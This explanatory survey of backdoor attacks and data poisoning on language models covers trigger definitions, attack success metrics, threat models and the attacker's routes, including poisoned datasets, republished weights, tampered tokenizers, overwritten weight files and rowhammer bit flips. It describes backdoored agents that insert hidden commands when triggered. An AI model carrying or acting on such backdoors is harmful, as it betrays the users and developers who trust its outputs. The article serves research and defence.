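# Backdoor Attacks and Data Poisoning on Pre-trained Language Models: What Access the Attacker Needs

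## What is a backdoor in a pre-trained language model?

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that the model learns in training and shows only when its input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The trigger makes the model produce an output that an attacker chose in advance, while on other inputs the model works as its users expect. The name comes from computer security. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, compare the attack to malicious code in an operating system that admits anyone who types a secret password and otherwise leaves the system running normally. A model's backdoor is harder to find than such code because it is stored in the same millions of numbers that produce the model's normal behaviour.

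Researchers have planted backdoors in many kinds of language model since about 2019. Each experiment gives the attacker some form of access, such as the ability to add examples to a training set or to publish a model that the victim downloads. People disagree about whether real attackers have that kind of access, and the disagreement centers on how these models are built and where their parts come from.

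### From a base model to a classifier or an assistant

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. The smaller standard version of BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, has about 110 million of them. Text enters as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and numbers come out. To train the model, an algorithm measures how wrong its outputs are with a loss function L, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. For a model F with weights θ and training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), training searches for

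θ* = arg min Σᵢ L(F_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Because a language model learns its rules from training data, any pattern in that data that helps lower the loss can end up in its weights, including one that an attacker put there.

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, describe the common two-stage process for training a language model. The model is first trained on a large amount of unlabelled text (pre-training), and then someone trains it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task (fine-tuning). Most organisations cannot afford pre-training, so they download weights that someone else has produced.

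The second stage depends on the model. BERT is pre-trained to fill in words that have been hidden in a passage. To turn it into a classifier, a developer adds a small output layer that computes a score for each class from BERT's vector for a special token at the start of the input, then trains on labelled examples. Kurita and colleagues updated all the weights in this step, as is usual, so their fine-tuning changed the base model as well as the new layer.

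GPT-style models learn in pre-training to predict the next token, and they can classify text without any new layer. The developer writes a prompt that ends where the label should come and checks whether the model gives a higher probability to "Positive" or "Negative". Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, put four solved examples in the prompt to show the model the task. This technique, called in-context learning, does not change the weights. Developers can also fine-tune such a model, and companies that build chat assistants and agents do so extensively, using example conversations and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights towards responses that earn a high score. All changes to the weights after pre-training are called post-training.

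### Poisoned data and the formal definition

Data poisoning means changing or adding training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. It is the usual way to plant a backdoor. The attacker picks a trigger function t, which takes a text x and returns the same text with the trigger in it, and a target output y*. In a spam filter, y* might be the label "not spam". The attacker then makes m poisoned examples and mixes them with n clean ones. In a slightly simplified version of the notation that Kandpal and colleagues use, the victim's training set becomes

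D_poisoned = {(xᵢ, yᵢ) : i = 1, …, n} ∪ {(t(xⱼ), y*) : j = 1, …, m}.

The poison rate is m / (n + m), the share of the training set that is poisoned. Some researchers divide by n alone, which makes little difference when m is small relative to n. For a fixed m, the rate falls as the dataset grows. For example, 100 poisoned examples are 1% of a training set of 10,000 but 0.01% of one with a million.

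The model learns the backdoor through ordinary training. Clean examples keep it accurate on normal text, while the poisoned examples all pair the trigger with the target label y*, so the easiest way to lower the loss on both is to learn the task plus an exception for the trigger. Usually the attacker inserts the trigger into texts whose true label differs from y* and relabels them as y*. An attacker can also insert the trigger only into texts already labeled y*. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* that this second method is harder to spot in the data but also makes the backdoor harder for the model to learn.

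The definition of a backdoor concerns the finished model, however it came about. For a task with correct answers y, the backdoored model F′ must satisfy two conditions relative to an honest model F:

P[F′(t(x)) = y*] ≈ 1 and P[F′(x) = y] ≥ P[F(x) = y].

In words, the trigger nearly always produces the target output, and accuracy on normal inputs is no worse than before. For general-purpose models, Kandpal and colleagues add the condition that performance on unrelated tasks must also hold up. In practice, researchers accept a small loss on both normal inputs and unrelated tasks. For a text generator, y* can be a label, a kind of response, or an action that an agent takes. An attacker who controls the weights may not need poisoned data, since Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, include setting the weights by hand among the attacker's options.

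Gu and colleagues suggest picturing a backdoored model as two networks side by side, one that does the task and one that detects the trigger, with a final layer that lets the detector override the task network's output. The victim would notice an added network, so the original one has to do both jobs. In their backdoored traffic-sign model, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, found something comparable in BERT. When they inserted a trigger sentence into a film review, the attention scores that feed the final classification were concentrated on that sentence, with almost none on the review.

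### How backdoors differ from neighbouring attacks

People often confuse backdoors with several other attacks that make a model misbehave. These attacks differ from backdoors in when the attacker acts and what the attacker changes.

| Attack | When the attacker acts | What the attacker changes | Effect on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Before deployment, and again when the trigger goes in | Training data, training code or weights | Little or none |
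| Untargeted poisoning | Before deployment | Training data | Accuracy falls |
| Adversarial example | While the model is in use | A single input | None |
| Prompt injection | While the model is in use | Text in the prompt, or in a document the model processes | None |

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, classifies poisoning that degrades a whole model as a violation of availability and backdoor poisoning as a violation of integrity. Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are small modifications to an input that cause an honestly trained model to get it wrong. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as bugs in non-malicious models. An attacker has to search for a modification that works, but can freely choose the trigger when planting a backdoor.

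Prompt injection can resemble a backdoor, but it doesn't change the model's weights. Suppose an attacker puts instructions on a web page. If an assistant retrieves the page and follows the instructions, that is prompt injection. If a developer later collects the page as training text and the model changes as a result, that is data poisoning.

The table also shows that after planting the backdoor, the attacker still has to get the trigger into the deployed model's input. A spammer can type it into an email. If the model runs inside a company on the company's own documents, the attacker needs a way to get the trigger into those documents, or a trigger that innocent users will supply themselves.

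### Three measures

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Researchers normally compute it on test inputs whose correct label is not y*. If y* is "positive", for example, a positive review classified as positive doesn't show that the trigger worked. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The false-trigger rate is the share of inputs on which the target behaviour appears although the real trigger is absent.

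An ASR is hard to interpret without a baseline, because models without a backdoor also make mistakes. Kurita and colleagues, who call essentially the same measure the "label flip rate", found a rate of 4.2% for an unpoisoned BERT in their sentiment test. The baseline matters more when the trigger is a writing style or a sentence structure, since rewriting a whole sentence can cause even a clean model to misclassify it. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, found that the trigger was not the main source of the high ASRs reported for such attacks. They propose subtracting the clean model's rate on the same triggered inputs from the backdoored model's ASR.

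There are two kinds of false trigger, and researchers measure them differently. One is the near miss, which contains only part of the real trigger. Yang and colleagues tested near misses on a BERT model backdoored with a long, natural-sounding sentence as the trigger. The attack success rate was 95.97%, and clean accuracy was 93.41%, against 93.46% for a model without the backdoor. They then inserted shorter sentences made from parts of the trigger. Two of these flipped the model's predictions on 94.41% and 92.65% of negative reviews, and a third did so on 39.59%. Because a reviewer might well write such sentences, ordinary customers could discover the backdoor by accident.

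The other approach counts false activations on general traffic. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) planted backdoors in agents that can call tools, then ran 1,000 triggered queries and 5,000 general-purpose ones for each configuration. The attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 94% in every configuration. Single-word triggers falsely activated the backdoor on 0.8 to 1.2% of the general queries, and two-word combinations did so on 0.2 to 0.3%. A low false activation rate does not rule out the problem that Yang and colleagues found, because general queries may contain few phrases that nearly match the trigger.

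### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a company fine-tunes BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Its training set has 10,000 reviews, and 100 of them come from an attacker who took negative reviews, inserted a bland sentence about a visit to the cinema, and labelled them positive. The poison rate is 100 / 10,000, or 1%.

The company keeps 2,000 untouched reviews for testing, half of them negative. The backdoored model classifies 1,838 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 1,838 / 2,000 = 91.9%. A model trained without the poison would have classified 1,844 correctly, or 92.2%.

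To measure the attack success rate (ASR), a researcher who knows the trigger inserts it into the 1,000 negative test reviews. The backdoored model classifies 950 of them as positive, an ASR of 95%. The clean model classifies 80 of the same texts as positive, or 8%, so the backdoor accounts for about 87 percentage points of the ASR.

To measure the false-trigger rate, the researcher replaces the trigger with a similar sentence that shares half its words. The backdoored model then classifies 140 of the 1,000 negative reviews as positive, a rate of 14%. It had already misclassified 82 of the reviews with nothing inserted, so more than half of that 14% is probably ordinary error.

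In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, Dai and Chen (2019) trained an LSTM classifier, an older kind of network that processes text one word after another, on 10,000 film reviews from IMDB plus 100 poisoned ones. The attack success rate (ASR) was 82% with a five-word trigger sentence, 90% with ten words and 95% with fifteen. Test accuracy stayed between 84.0 and 84.4%, against 84.5% for the clean model. With only 50 poisoned reviews, ASR fell to between 58 and 78%.

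### Why an accuracy test misses the backdoor

In the invented case, the company measures 91.9% accuracy and has no reason to worry. It never trained a model without the backdoor, so it can't compare this with the 92.2% that model would score, and a gap of six reviews in 2,000 could easily be chance. Sometimes a backdoored model is no less accurate on clean inputs. Gu and colleagues backdoored a handwritten-digit classifier in 90 ways, and its error on clean images ranged from 0.17 percentage points above that of the model without a backdoor to 0.05 points below.

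A backdoor can lower measured accuracy by at most the share of test inputs that contain the trigger. A test set of ordinary reviews almost never contains an unusual trigger. Even if one of the company's 2,000 reviews did, accuracy would drop by at most 0.05 percentage points. A larger test set drawn from the same kind of text does not help, because the share stays the same.

The company could instead search for the trigger. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so testing each one alone is feasible. But there are about 900 million ordered pairs, and a trigger may also be a whole sentence or a writing style.

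### From images to BERT

Research on backdoors began with image models. Gu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign detector that worked normally but classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the image included a small sticker. They also found that the backdoor weakened but persisted when a victim retrained part of such a model for a new purpose. After retraining on clean Swedish signs, a backdoored model originally trained on American signs scored 74.9% on normal images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, while a model without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. In the same year, Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't need to control the training process. Adding about 50 poisoned images to a face-recognition dataset of around 600,000 gave an attack success rate above 90%.

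Text is harder to alter than images without changing the meaning. Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) note in *BadNL* that a picture keeps its meaning when a few pixels change, whereas one added letter turns "not" into "knot" and may reverse a sentence. Dai and Chen avoided this problem by using neutral sentences as triggers. Kurita and colleagues then planted backdoors in BERT's downloadable weights that could survive the victim's own fine-tuning. An attacker targeting a GPT-style model also doesn't know how the user will word the prompt. Kandpal and colleagues tested 12 prompts not used in the poisoning, and the backdoor in their largest model, with 6 billion parameters, kept an attack success rate above 90% on all of them.

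### Where an attacker could intervene

Cui and colleagues group attacks by what the attacker releases, whether a dataset, a pre-trained model or a fine-tuned one. Following a model from its first training text to daily use gives a somewhat longer list of openings:

- **The pre-training corpus.** Developers collect much of this text from the public web, where strangers can write.
- **The fine-tuning data.** These datasets are smaller, and they may come from contractors, users or public downloads.
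- **The training code.** Whoever runs or edits it can alter the data, the loss function or the resulting weights.
- **The published weights.** An attacker can upload a backdoored model for others to download, or replace a good copy with a bad one.
- **The running system.** Someone who breaks into the machine that serves the model can swap or edit its weights there.

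## What access does each standard threat model give the attacker?

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. NIST (2025) classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage of the model's life at which the attacker acts. In a talk on the taxonomy, Vassilev listed four capabilities: control over the training set, control over the model, control over source code, and query access, which means being able to send the model inputs and see its outputs.

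In the earlier example of a company that trains BERT to sort film reviews into positive and negative, the attacker might be a film distributor whose goal is to have bad reviews of its films classified as positive. The distributor may know that the company uses BERT, or even which reviews it trains on. Its capabilities may include posting reviews on a site that the company copies, publishing a model that the company downloads, or logging in to the company's server.

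An attacker often has knowledge without capability, or the reverse. Anyone can download BERT and read every weight, but this doesn't let them change the copy on the company's disk. Someone who posts reviews on the site that the company copies can change the company's training set without seeing it.

### Releasing a dataset, a pre-trained model or a fine-tuned model

Cui and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker releases and also describe how much access the attacker has to the task data, the victim model and the training process.

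The strongest assumption about task data is that the attacker has the exact dataset the victim will train on. Other attackers know the task but not the dataset, and use proxy data, such as a different set of film reviews. Some don't know the task and have only plain, unlabelled text. Cui and colleagues call attackers model-blind if they know nothing about the victim model. Others need the model's outputs, which can include its internal vectors, and some need gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would change the loss. Computing gradients requires the full model. Finally, an attacker may play no part in the training process, may run it and change the loss function, or may plant the backdoor in a separate round of training.

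An attacker who releases a dataset can modify any example in it, but does not know the victim's model or how the victim will train it. Cui and colleagues tick only task data for this scenario in their summary table. The attacker has this access because the victim downloads and trains on the attacker's dataset, not because the attacker has obtained the victim's private data. Cui and colleagues call access to the target training set the strongest assumption about data, but they also call it practical wherever developers train on public datasets from third parties.

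An attacker who releases a pre-trained model controls that model and its training, but doesn't know the victim's task and has only plain text to work with. The backdoor therefore has to work on whatever task the victim chooses later. *BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) inserts triggers into ordinary sentences and replaces the word that the model should predict with a random one. The model learns to compute wrong internal vectors when a trigger appears, which tends to cause errors in the classifier that a victim builds on top. The attacker has little control over which wrong answer the classifier gives. When Cui and colleagues tested two other attacks of this kind, they had to feed each trigger to the finished classifier to learn which label it produced. A real attacker would need query access to do the same.

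In the least restricted case, an attacker who releases a fine-tuned model has access to the task or target data, the model and the training process. The victim may use the model as it is or fine-tune it again on private data. Cui and colleagues simulate the second case by planting the backdoor with one dataset and then fine-tuning on a clean dataset from the same domain. They put the weight-poisoning attack of Kurita and colleagues in this group because the attacker prepares the weights for a known task, even though the paper's title refers to pre-trained models.

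The number of ticks rises from one for a dataset to three for a fine-tuned model, but this doesn't mean that the attack gets harder. An attacker who releases a model has full access to their own copy before anyone else has it, so they can get all three ticks while knowing almost nothing about the victim. They can't control whether the victim picks their model. Cui and colleagues also point out that the categories overlap, since anyone who can poison a dataset can also train a model on it and release that model.

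### Tampering with a training or running system

All three scenarios end with a victim downloading something. They leave out attackers who interfere with the systems that train or run the model. In 2017, Gu and colleagues studied such an attacker, who could freely change the training procedure. Most earlier work on poisoning had let the attacker influence only a fixed share of the data.

An attacker can sometimes get this access without a break-in. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Overview of Backdoor Attacks in Large Language Models*, describe a developer who lacks computing power and uploads the training data and schedule to a third-party platform. An attacker who secretly controls the platform then has everything the attack needs.

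*Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) mentions two more attacks from earlier research. In one, the attacker changes only the code that computes the loss, relies on nobody noticing, and may never touch the victim's computer. In the other, the attacker exploits hardware faults on the victim's device to alter data in the running program's memory.

An attacker can also tamper with a model after an honest publisher releases it and before the victim receives it. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) assumes an attacker who can overwrite a published model file. This could be a malicious maintainer, someone who has taken over the publisher's account, or someone who intercepts the download. The attacker has a small reference text but no access to the victim's training data, prompts or outputs.

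### The routes compared

The table separates an attacker who writes a whole dataset from one who contributes to a dataset that someone else assembles, because the two cases differ in the published threat models.

| Route | Task data | Model | Training process | Victim's own systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a dataset | Writes all of it | No access | No access | No access |
| Contribute to data that the victim collects | Writes a small part | No access | No access | No access |
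| Publish a pre-trained model | None, only plain text | Full control before release | Full control before release, none over fine-tuning | No access |
| Publish a fine-tuned model | Target or proxy data | Full control before release | Full control before release | No access |
| Replace a published model file | None of the victim's | Can overwrite the file | None over the victim's | No access, but needs the publisher's account or the download path |
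| Tamper with training | From none to all, depending on the point of entry | Indirect or full control | Control of the code or platform | Needed, unless the victim outsources training or imports the code |
| Tamper with the running system | None | Can change weights on disk or in memory | None | Needed |

For the film-review company, the rows look like this:

- **Publishing a dataset.** The distributor posts 10,000 labelled reviews, 100 of them poisoned, and the company trains on the collection. The distributor never learns whether the company used BERT or something else.
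- **Contributing data.** The distributor posts 100 reviews on a site that the company copies. If the company takes star ratings as labels, the distributor chooses the labels too. If the company pays people to label the reviews, the distributor loses that control and has to put the trigger into reviews that really are positive, which makes the backdoor harder for the model to learn.
- **Publishing a pre-trained model.** The distributor uploads an altered BERT. The company adds its own output layer and fine-tunes on reviews that the distributor has never seen.
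- **Publishing a fine-tuned model.** The distributor uploads a finished sentiment classifier, trained on public film reviews. The company installs it, perhaps after some more training.
- **Replacing a model file.** The company chooses a well-known classifier from a publisher with a good reputation, but the distributor has taken over the publisher's account and swapped the file.
- **Tampering with training.** The company rents a training service whose operator works for the distributor, or it imports training code that the distributor has edited.
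- **Tampering with the running system.** An intruder edits the weights on the company's server. The company tested its model before the edit, so even a perfect test at that point would have found nothing.

### "White-box", "black-box" and "realistic"

Security researchers usually call an attack white-box when the attacker can see inside the system and black-box when the attacker can see only inputs and outputs. Backdoor researchers use these terms inconsistently. For example, they have different names for the setting where an attacker can add examples to the training data but knows nothing about the model. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, describes data poisoning as an approach that "often assumes white-box access", since the attacker can manipulate the dataset. In their survey, Yang and colleagues call this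 attacker black-box. Li and colleagues call the setting grey-box, and Cui and colleagues describe the attacker as model-blind.

Li and colleagues use "white-box" for attackers who plant a backdoor in a model and upload it to a public repository. They class the attack on the victim's memory as "black-box" because that attacker has no part in training. Under these labels, a white-box attacker needs only a website account, which is easier to get than the access inside the victim's computer that a black-box attacker may need.

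Researchers also disagree about which kind of access is realistic. In *BadNL*, Chen and colleagues give the attacker "complete control of the generation of the poisoned dataset" but no knowledge of the model, and they call this a "practical setting". They criticise Kurita and colleagues' attack because it requires editing the embedding layer, which stores a vector for each token, and they call this "not a realistic assumption".

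Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models*, instead give the attacker "white-box access to language models from popular model repositories" but no access to the training data. They consider this "realistic as most language models are publicly available". Their attack, TFLexAttack, involves no training. It alters the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and gives each one a number, so that the model receives a different word in place of a chosen word, or an extra word beside it. The attacker then republishes the model with the altered tokenizer. For this attack, the "task data" entry for a published fine-tuned model could read "none".

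The *BadPre* attacker has "full knowledge about the pre-trained foundation model" but none about the tasks it is later used for. An earlier attack required knowledge of the task and its training data, which Chen and colleagues call "not easy to satisfy in practice". More recent papers still differ on what access is realistic. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) assumes control over the training data alone, and describes this as a "more challenging and realistic scenario". *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) assumes only that the attacker can edit and republish an open model, without any clean data, and describes this as "highly practical".

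These claims conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different victims. A company that trains on a public dataset is exposed to the *BadNL* attacker, while one that installs a downloaded classifier is exposed to the TFLexAttack attacker. Editing the embedding layer is unrealistic if the attacker must gain access to the victim's copy of the model, but easy if the attacker publishes the model that the victim downloads. A company that builds its own models may well keep its training data secret, but strangers can still write some of the web pages it collects.

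Even the word "poisoning" is used in different ways. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that some researchers use it only when a victim trains on altered data, which the review calls data poisoning. Others also use it when the attacker runs the training and hands over a finished model, which the review calls model poisoning. According to the review, many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can test the attack on it beforehand. An attacker who only posts text on the web would rarely have that advantage, and readers can't tell from the term "data poisoning" whether an experiment assumed it.

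### Why results from different scenarios don't compare

Cui and colleagues complain that earlier work tends to "mix these scenarios up", which leads to "ambiguous settings and unfair comparisons". For example, a victim can inspect a released dataset, so a higher poison rate makes discovery more likely. An attacker who releases a model never shows anyone the training data and can poison as much of it as helps. In their tests, most of the dataset attacks came close to a 100% attack success rate (ASR) at poison rates of 10% or more, and did worse at low rates. A model-releasing attack that also reaches 100% is not directly comparable, because the attacker did not have to keep the poison rate low to avoid discovery.

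Cui and colleagues recommend a different test for each scenario. For released datasets, researchers should report results at several poison rates and say whether the poisoned examples keep their true labels. For pre-trained models, they should test whether the backdoor still works on several tasks after the victim fine-tunes the model. For fine-tuned models, they should measure the attack success rate both on the model as released and after further training on clean data, because one attack's success rate fell from 100% to about 17% when Cui and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a larger clean dataset.

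*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), a benchmark of poisoning attacks, similarly argues that reported success often depended on particular and sometimes unrealistic choices of model and training method. This made it hard to judge how well the attacks would work outside the experiment.

### Getting the trigger to the deployed model

None of the routes in the table delivers the trigger. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) treats delivery as a separate activation phase, and *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) counts access to test data as a requirement for exploiting a backdoor.

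Papers often give this second requirement little attention. In *BadPre*, Chen and colleagues state under capabilities that the attacker has no control over the model once someone downloads it, but their activation step assumes the attacker can query the finished model. If the downstream developer runs it privately, the attacker cannot query it and the backdoor goes unused.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a definition that makes the delivery problem visible. A backdoored agent chooses its action a from one of two distributions:

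p(a | x, e, m, h) = p_mal(a | x, e, m, h) if T(x, e, m, h) = 1, and p_benign(a | x, e, m, h) if T(x, e, m, h) = 0.

Here x is the current conversation, e is the environment (such as retrieved documents and tool descriptions), m is stored memory or configuration, and h is the harness, the software around the model that runs its tools. The test T returns 1 when the trigger is present. A trigger can arrive through x, e, m or h, and different people can write to each.

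**The attacker types the trigger.** *BadAgent* (2024) calls putting the trigger directly into the model's input an active attack. If the public can use the system, as with a spam filter or public chatbot, the attacker needs no more access than any other user. To attack an internal tool this way, the attacker would have to work at the organization that uses it.

**The attacker plants the trigger where the model will read it.** The passive attack in *BadAgent* puts the trigger in the environment the agent interacts with. *Watch Out for Your Agents!* (2024) describes triggers hidden in the observations an agent receives as it works, and in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) the trigger can be a particular file in a directory. The attacker doesn't need an account on the victim's system but must be able to write to something the agent will open, which is easy for a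 public web page and hard for a private folder.

**The victim supplies the trigger unknowingly.** *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025) distinguishes backdoors "triggered by attacker" from those "triggered by user". In the user-triggered kind, the trigger is a common word, such as a politician's name, and the victims are the users who type it and get a slanted answer. In *BadLingual* (2025), the trigger is the language the user writes in, so the backdoor targets speakers of that language. Li and colleagues describe a mixture of the attacker-triggered and user-triggered kinds, in which the attacker writes a question and users copy it into the system.

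Some backdoors act on inputs the attacker has left unchanged, such as all those that mention a certain subject. Fendley and colleagues call this an "identity trigger". In *SilentCall* (2026), the trigger is the system date. The attacker trains and publishes a model for software agents but controls neither the user's prompts nor the computer on which the agent runs. When the date falls in a chosen year, the model adds a hidden command to those the task requires.

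With a trigger like this, the attacker doesn't have to get it into the model's input, but can't control when or for whom the backdoor activates. A common word or a date will activate it for many people, any of whom may notice. A rare phrase known only to the attacker keeps the backdoor hidden, but the attacker must then find a way to get that phrase into the input.

The film distributor wants to flip bad reviews written by real customers, and it can't insert a trigger into those. It could put one in reviews it writes itself, but it could simply make those reviews positive without a backdoor. The trigger therefore has to be something customers write anyway, such as the film's title. Huang and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a government follows public reaction to its plans using a backdoored sentiment service that rates every comment naming a particular policy as negative.

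A typed trigger makes more sense when the attacker wants people to read a text that the classifier has misjudged. A spam message or a threat, for example, must keep its content to be useful to its sender. Sentiment classification is convenient for experiments and has plenty of public data, but many of these experiments test typed triggers, which would gain an attacker little in that setting.

### The objection that outsiders lack this access

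*Ten Years after ImageNet* (Chawla, Nakov and colleagues, 2022) argues that deep learning is more exposed to backdoor attacks than most learning settings. Its developers usually collect data from the web, and strangers can add to that data if the developers don't screen it. In most learning settings, the paper reports, people do not consider backdoor attacks practical, because such an attack "requires access to the training data used by developers and designers". This is a common objection, which holds that attackers need either the victim's machine or the victim's training data and that outsiders rarely have either.

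People who design attacks make the objection too, usually about each other's work. *A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (2024) dismisses most existing attacks as "not consistent with real-world scenarios" because they assume access to the original training data or to data with the same distribution. *BadNL* and *BadPre* make similar criticisms, quoted above. Li and colleagues object that the memory attack assumes an attacker who can change data belonging to the victim's running program. All of these researchers are introducing methods that need less of the access they criticize, or a different kind, so they have a reason to stress how hard it is to get. Their criticisms may still be correct, but this incentive explains why papers disagree about which assumptions are realistic.

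Other sources state the requirement more broadly. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) states that attackers who modify training data "require full access to the training datasets". *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) states that all training-time attacks share the limitation of needing dataset access, training infrastructure or the ability to fine-tune. The second statement is accurate, but some of these are much harder to get than others. Anyone with a suitable graphics card can fine-tune a small open model, while few people can get into another company's training cluster.

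Among the routes in the table, the part of the objection about the victim's machine applies only to tampering with the running system and to tampering with training that the victim does in-house. An attacker who replaces a published file needs to get into the publisher's account or the download path instead.

The part about data is strongest where an attacker needs to read a private training set or rewrite much of it. It doesn't apply to someone who publishes a dataset, because that person wrote the data. It is also too strong for someone who contributes a little to a large collection. The adversary in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) can inject documents making up at most 0.1% of the pre-training data. This adversary doesn't know the model's architecture or tokenizer, and controls neither the order of the documents nor any later training. This is much less than full access,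 though 0.1% of a trillion tokens is still a billion. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) instead gives the attacker a fixed number of examples, and mentions outside contractors as a possible route into fine-tuning data. For models that write code, *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) lists ordinary routes such as publishing a repository, proposing a change to a popular project and answering questions on a forum.

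How much data these contributors can poison depends on their resources. *Mithridates* (2023), which describes a tool for checking how easily a training pipeline can be backdoored, assumes an attacker who controls part of the data and needs roughly proportionally more resources to control a larger part. Moderators remove some of the poisoned posts, and a developer can limit how much text comes from any one source. Together, these measures increase the resources an attack requires but don't make it impossible.

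The objection about data is much weaker for published models, because the attacker can use proxy data, plain text or no data at all. It is less clear why a victim would choose the attacker's model. The *SilentCall* threat model assumes that users pick models by their benchmark scores and don't inspect the weights. Kandpal and colleagues consider a provider that is already popular, and note that a few companies supply the language models behind a very large number of applications. A dishonest employee of such a provider would already have the users' trust that an unknown uploader would need to earn.

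The objection also concerns only planting the backdoor. When a company runs a downloaded classifier privately, delivering the trigger may be harder.

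## When does an attack require breaking into the victim's machine?

The two tampering routes in the access table cover three attacks, not all of which require breaking into the victim's machine. Overwriting the weights on disk takes write permission on the machine. An attacker who flips bits of the weights in memory can start by renting a share of the graphics card the victim is using. Hostile code can also get into the training software through a library, which the victim may install voluntarily.

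### Overwriting the stored weights

Anyone who can write to a model's weights file can change what the model does, but knowing which weights to change is harder. Earlier methods chose them by computing gradients on the victim's own model. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a malicious script on the victim's computer can easily overwrite a few weights but is much less likely to complete a long analysis of the whole model.

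*Subnet Replacement* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same work, avoids the analysis. The attacker trains a very narrow network, with the same layers as the victim's model, to output roughly zero on ordinary images and a large number when the trigger is present. The attacker then writes this network over an equally narrow slice of the victim's model, disconnects the slice from the rest, and connects its output to the target class. The result resembles the trigger detector that Gu and colleagues imagined running beside a benign network, but it replaces part of the model instead of making the model larger. Large networks have more capacity than they need, so losing a thin slice reduces their accuracy only slightly.

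Qi and colleagues simulated this on ten separately trained copies of the image classifier VGG-16, using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. They replaced less than 0.05% of each model. The average attack success rate rose from 0.77% to 96.01%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.31 percentage points. In the later version, the attack on one VGG-16 reached a 100% success rate, and accuracy fell by 0.02 points. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the success rate was above 99%, and accuracy fell by less than one point.

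They also changed a model's weights in the memory of their laboratory server, once while the model was loading and once while it was running. This shows that the writing step works on a real machine, though they controlled that machine.

The attack has these preconditions:

- write access to the weights file, or to the memory of the program that runs the model
- knowledge of the architecture, but not of the weights
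- a small number of unlabelled images similar to the ones the victim's model processes

The second condition, knowing the model's architecture, is easy to meet. A company that fine-tunes a public model in secret keeps its weights private, but an attacker who knows which public model it started from knows the architecture. Write access is harder to get on a guarded server. Qi and colleagues think the weak point is the devices of ordinary users, who can be tricked into running malicious programs. Neither paper tested a language model.

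### Flipping bits in memory

A running model's weights are stored in memory chips as bits, or ones and zeros. Rowhammer is a hardware weakness in these chips. A program that accesses some rows of memory very rapidly can flip bits in neighbouring rows, even without permission to write to them. One flip can change a weight greatly, because computers store a weight as a number multiplied by a power of two. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a weight of −1.75 × 2⁻⁴, or about −0.109. Flipping one bit of the exponent turns it into −1.75 × 2¹², or −7,168.

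In *TBT*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) proposed using such flips to plant a backdoor, which they called a Targeted Bit Trojan. Their method finds the neurons with the most influence on the target class and computes an image patch that strongly activates them. It then finds a small change to the last layer that makes those neurons determine the output. For ResNet-18, an image classifier with 88 million bits of weights, this change required flipping 84 bits. The altered model assigned 92% of CIFAR-10 test images to the target class when the patch was added to them.

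Rakin and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows every weight and its storage format, has a small batch of test images, and can flip any chosen bit. They didn't carry out the flips on real memory. The last assumption turned out to be the weak one, because only some memory cells ever flip, and their locations differ on every chip. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the memory placement this attack requires as impossible.

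*Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) reports the first backdoor attack carried out from start to finish on real hardware. Flipping 10 of the 2.2 million bits in ResNet-20, a small classifier, gave the attack a 92% success rate and left accuracy on clean inputs above 89%.

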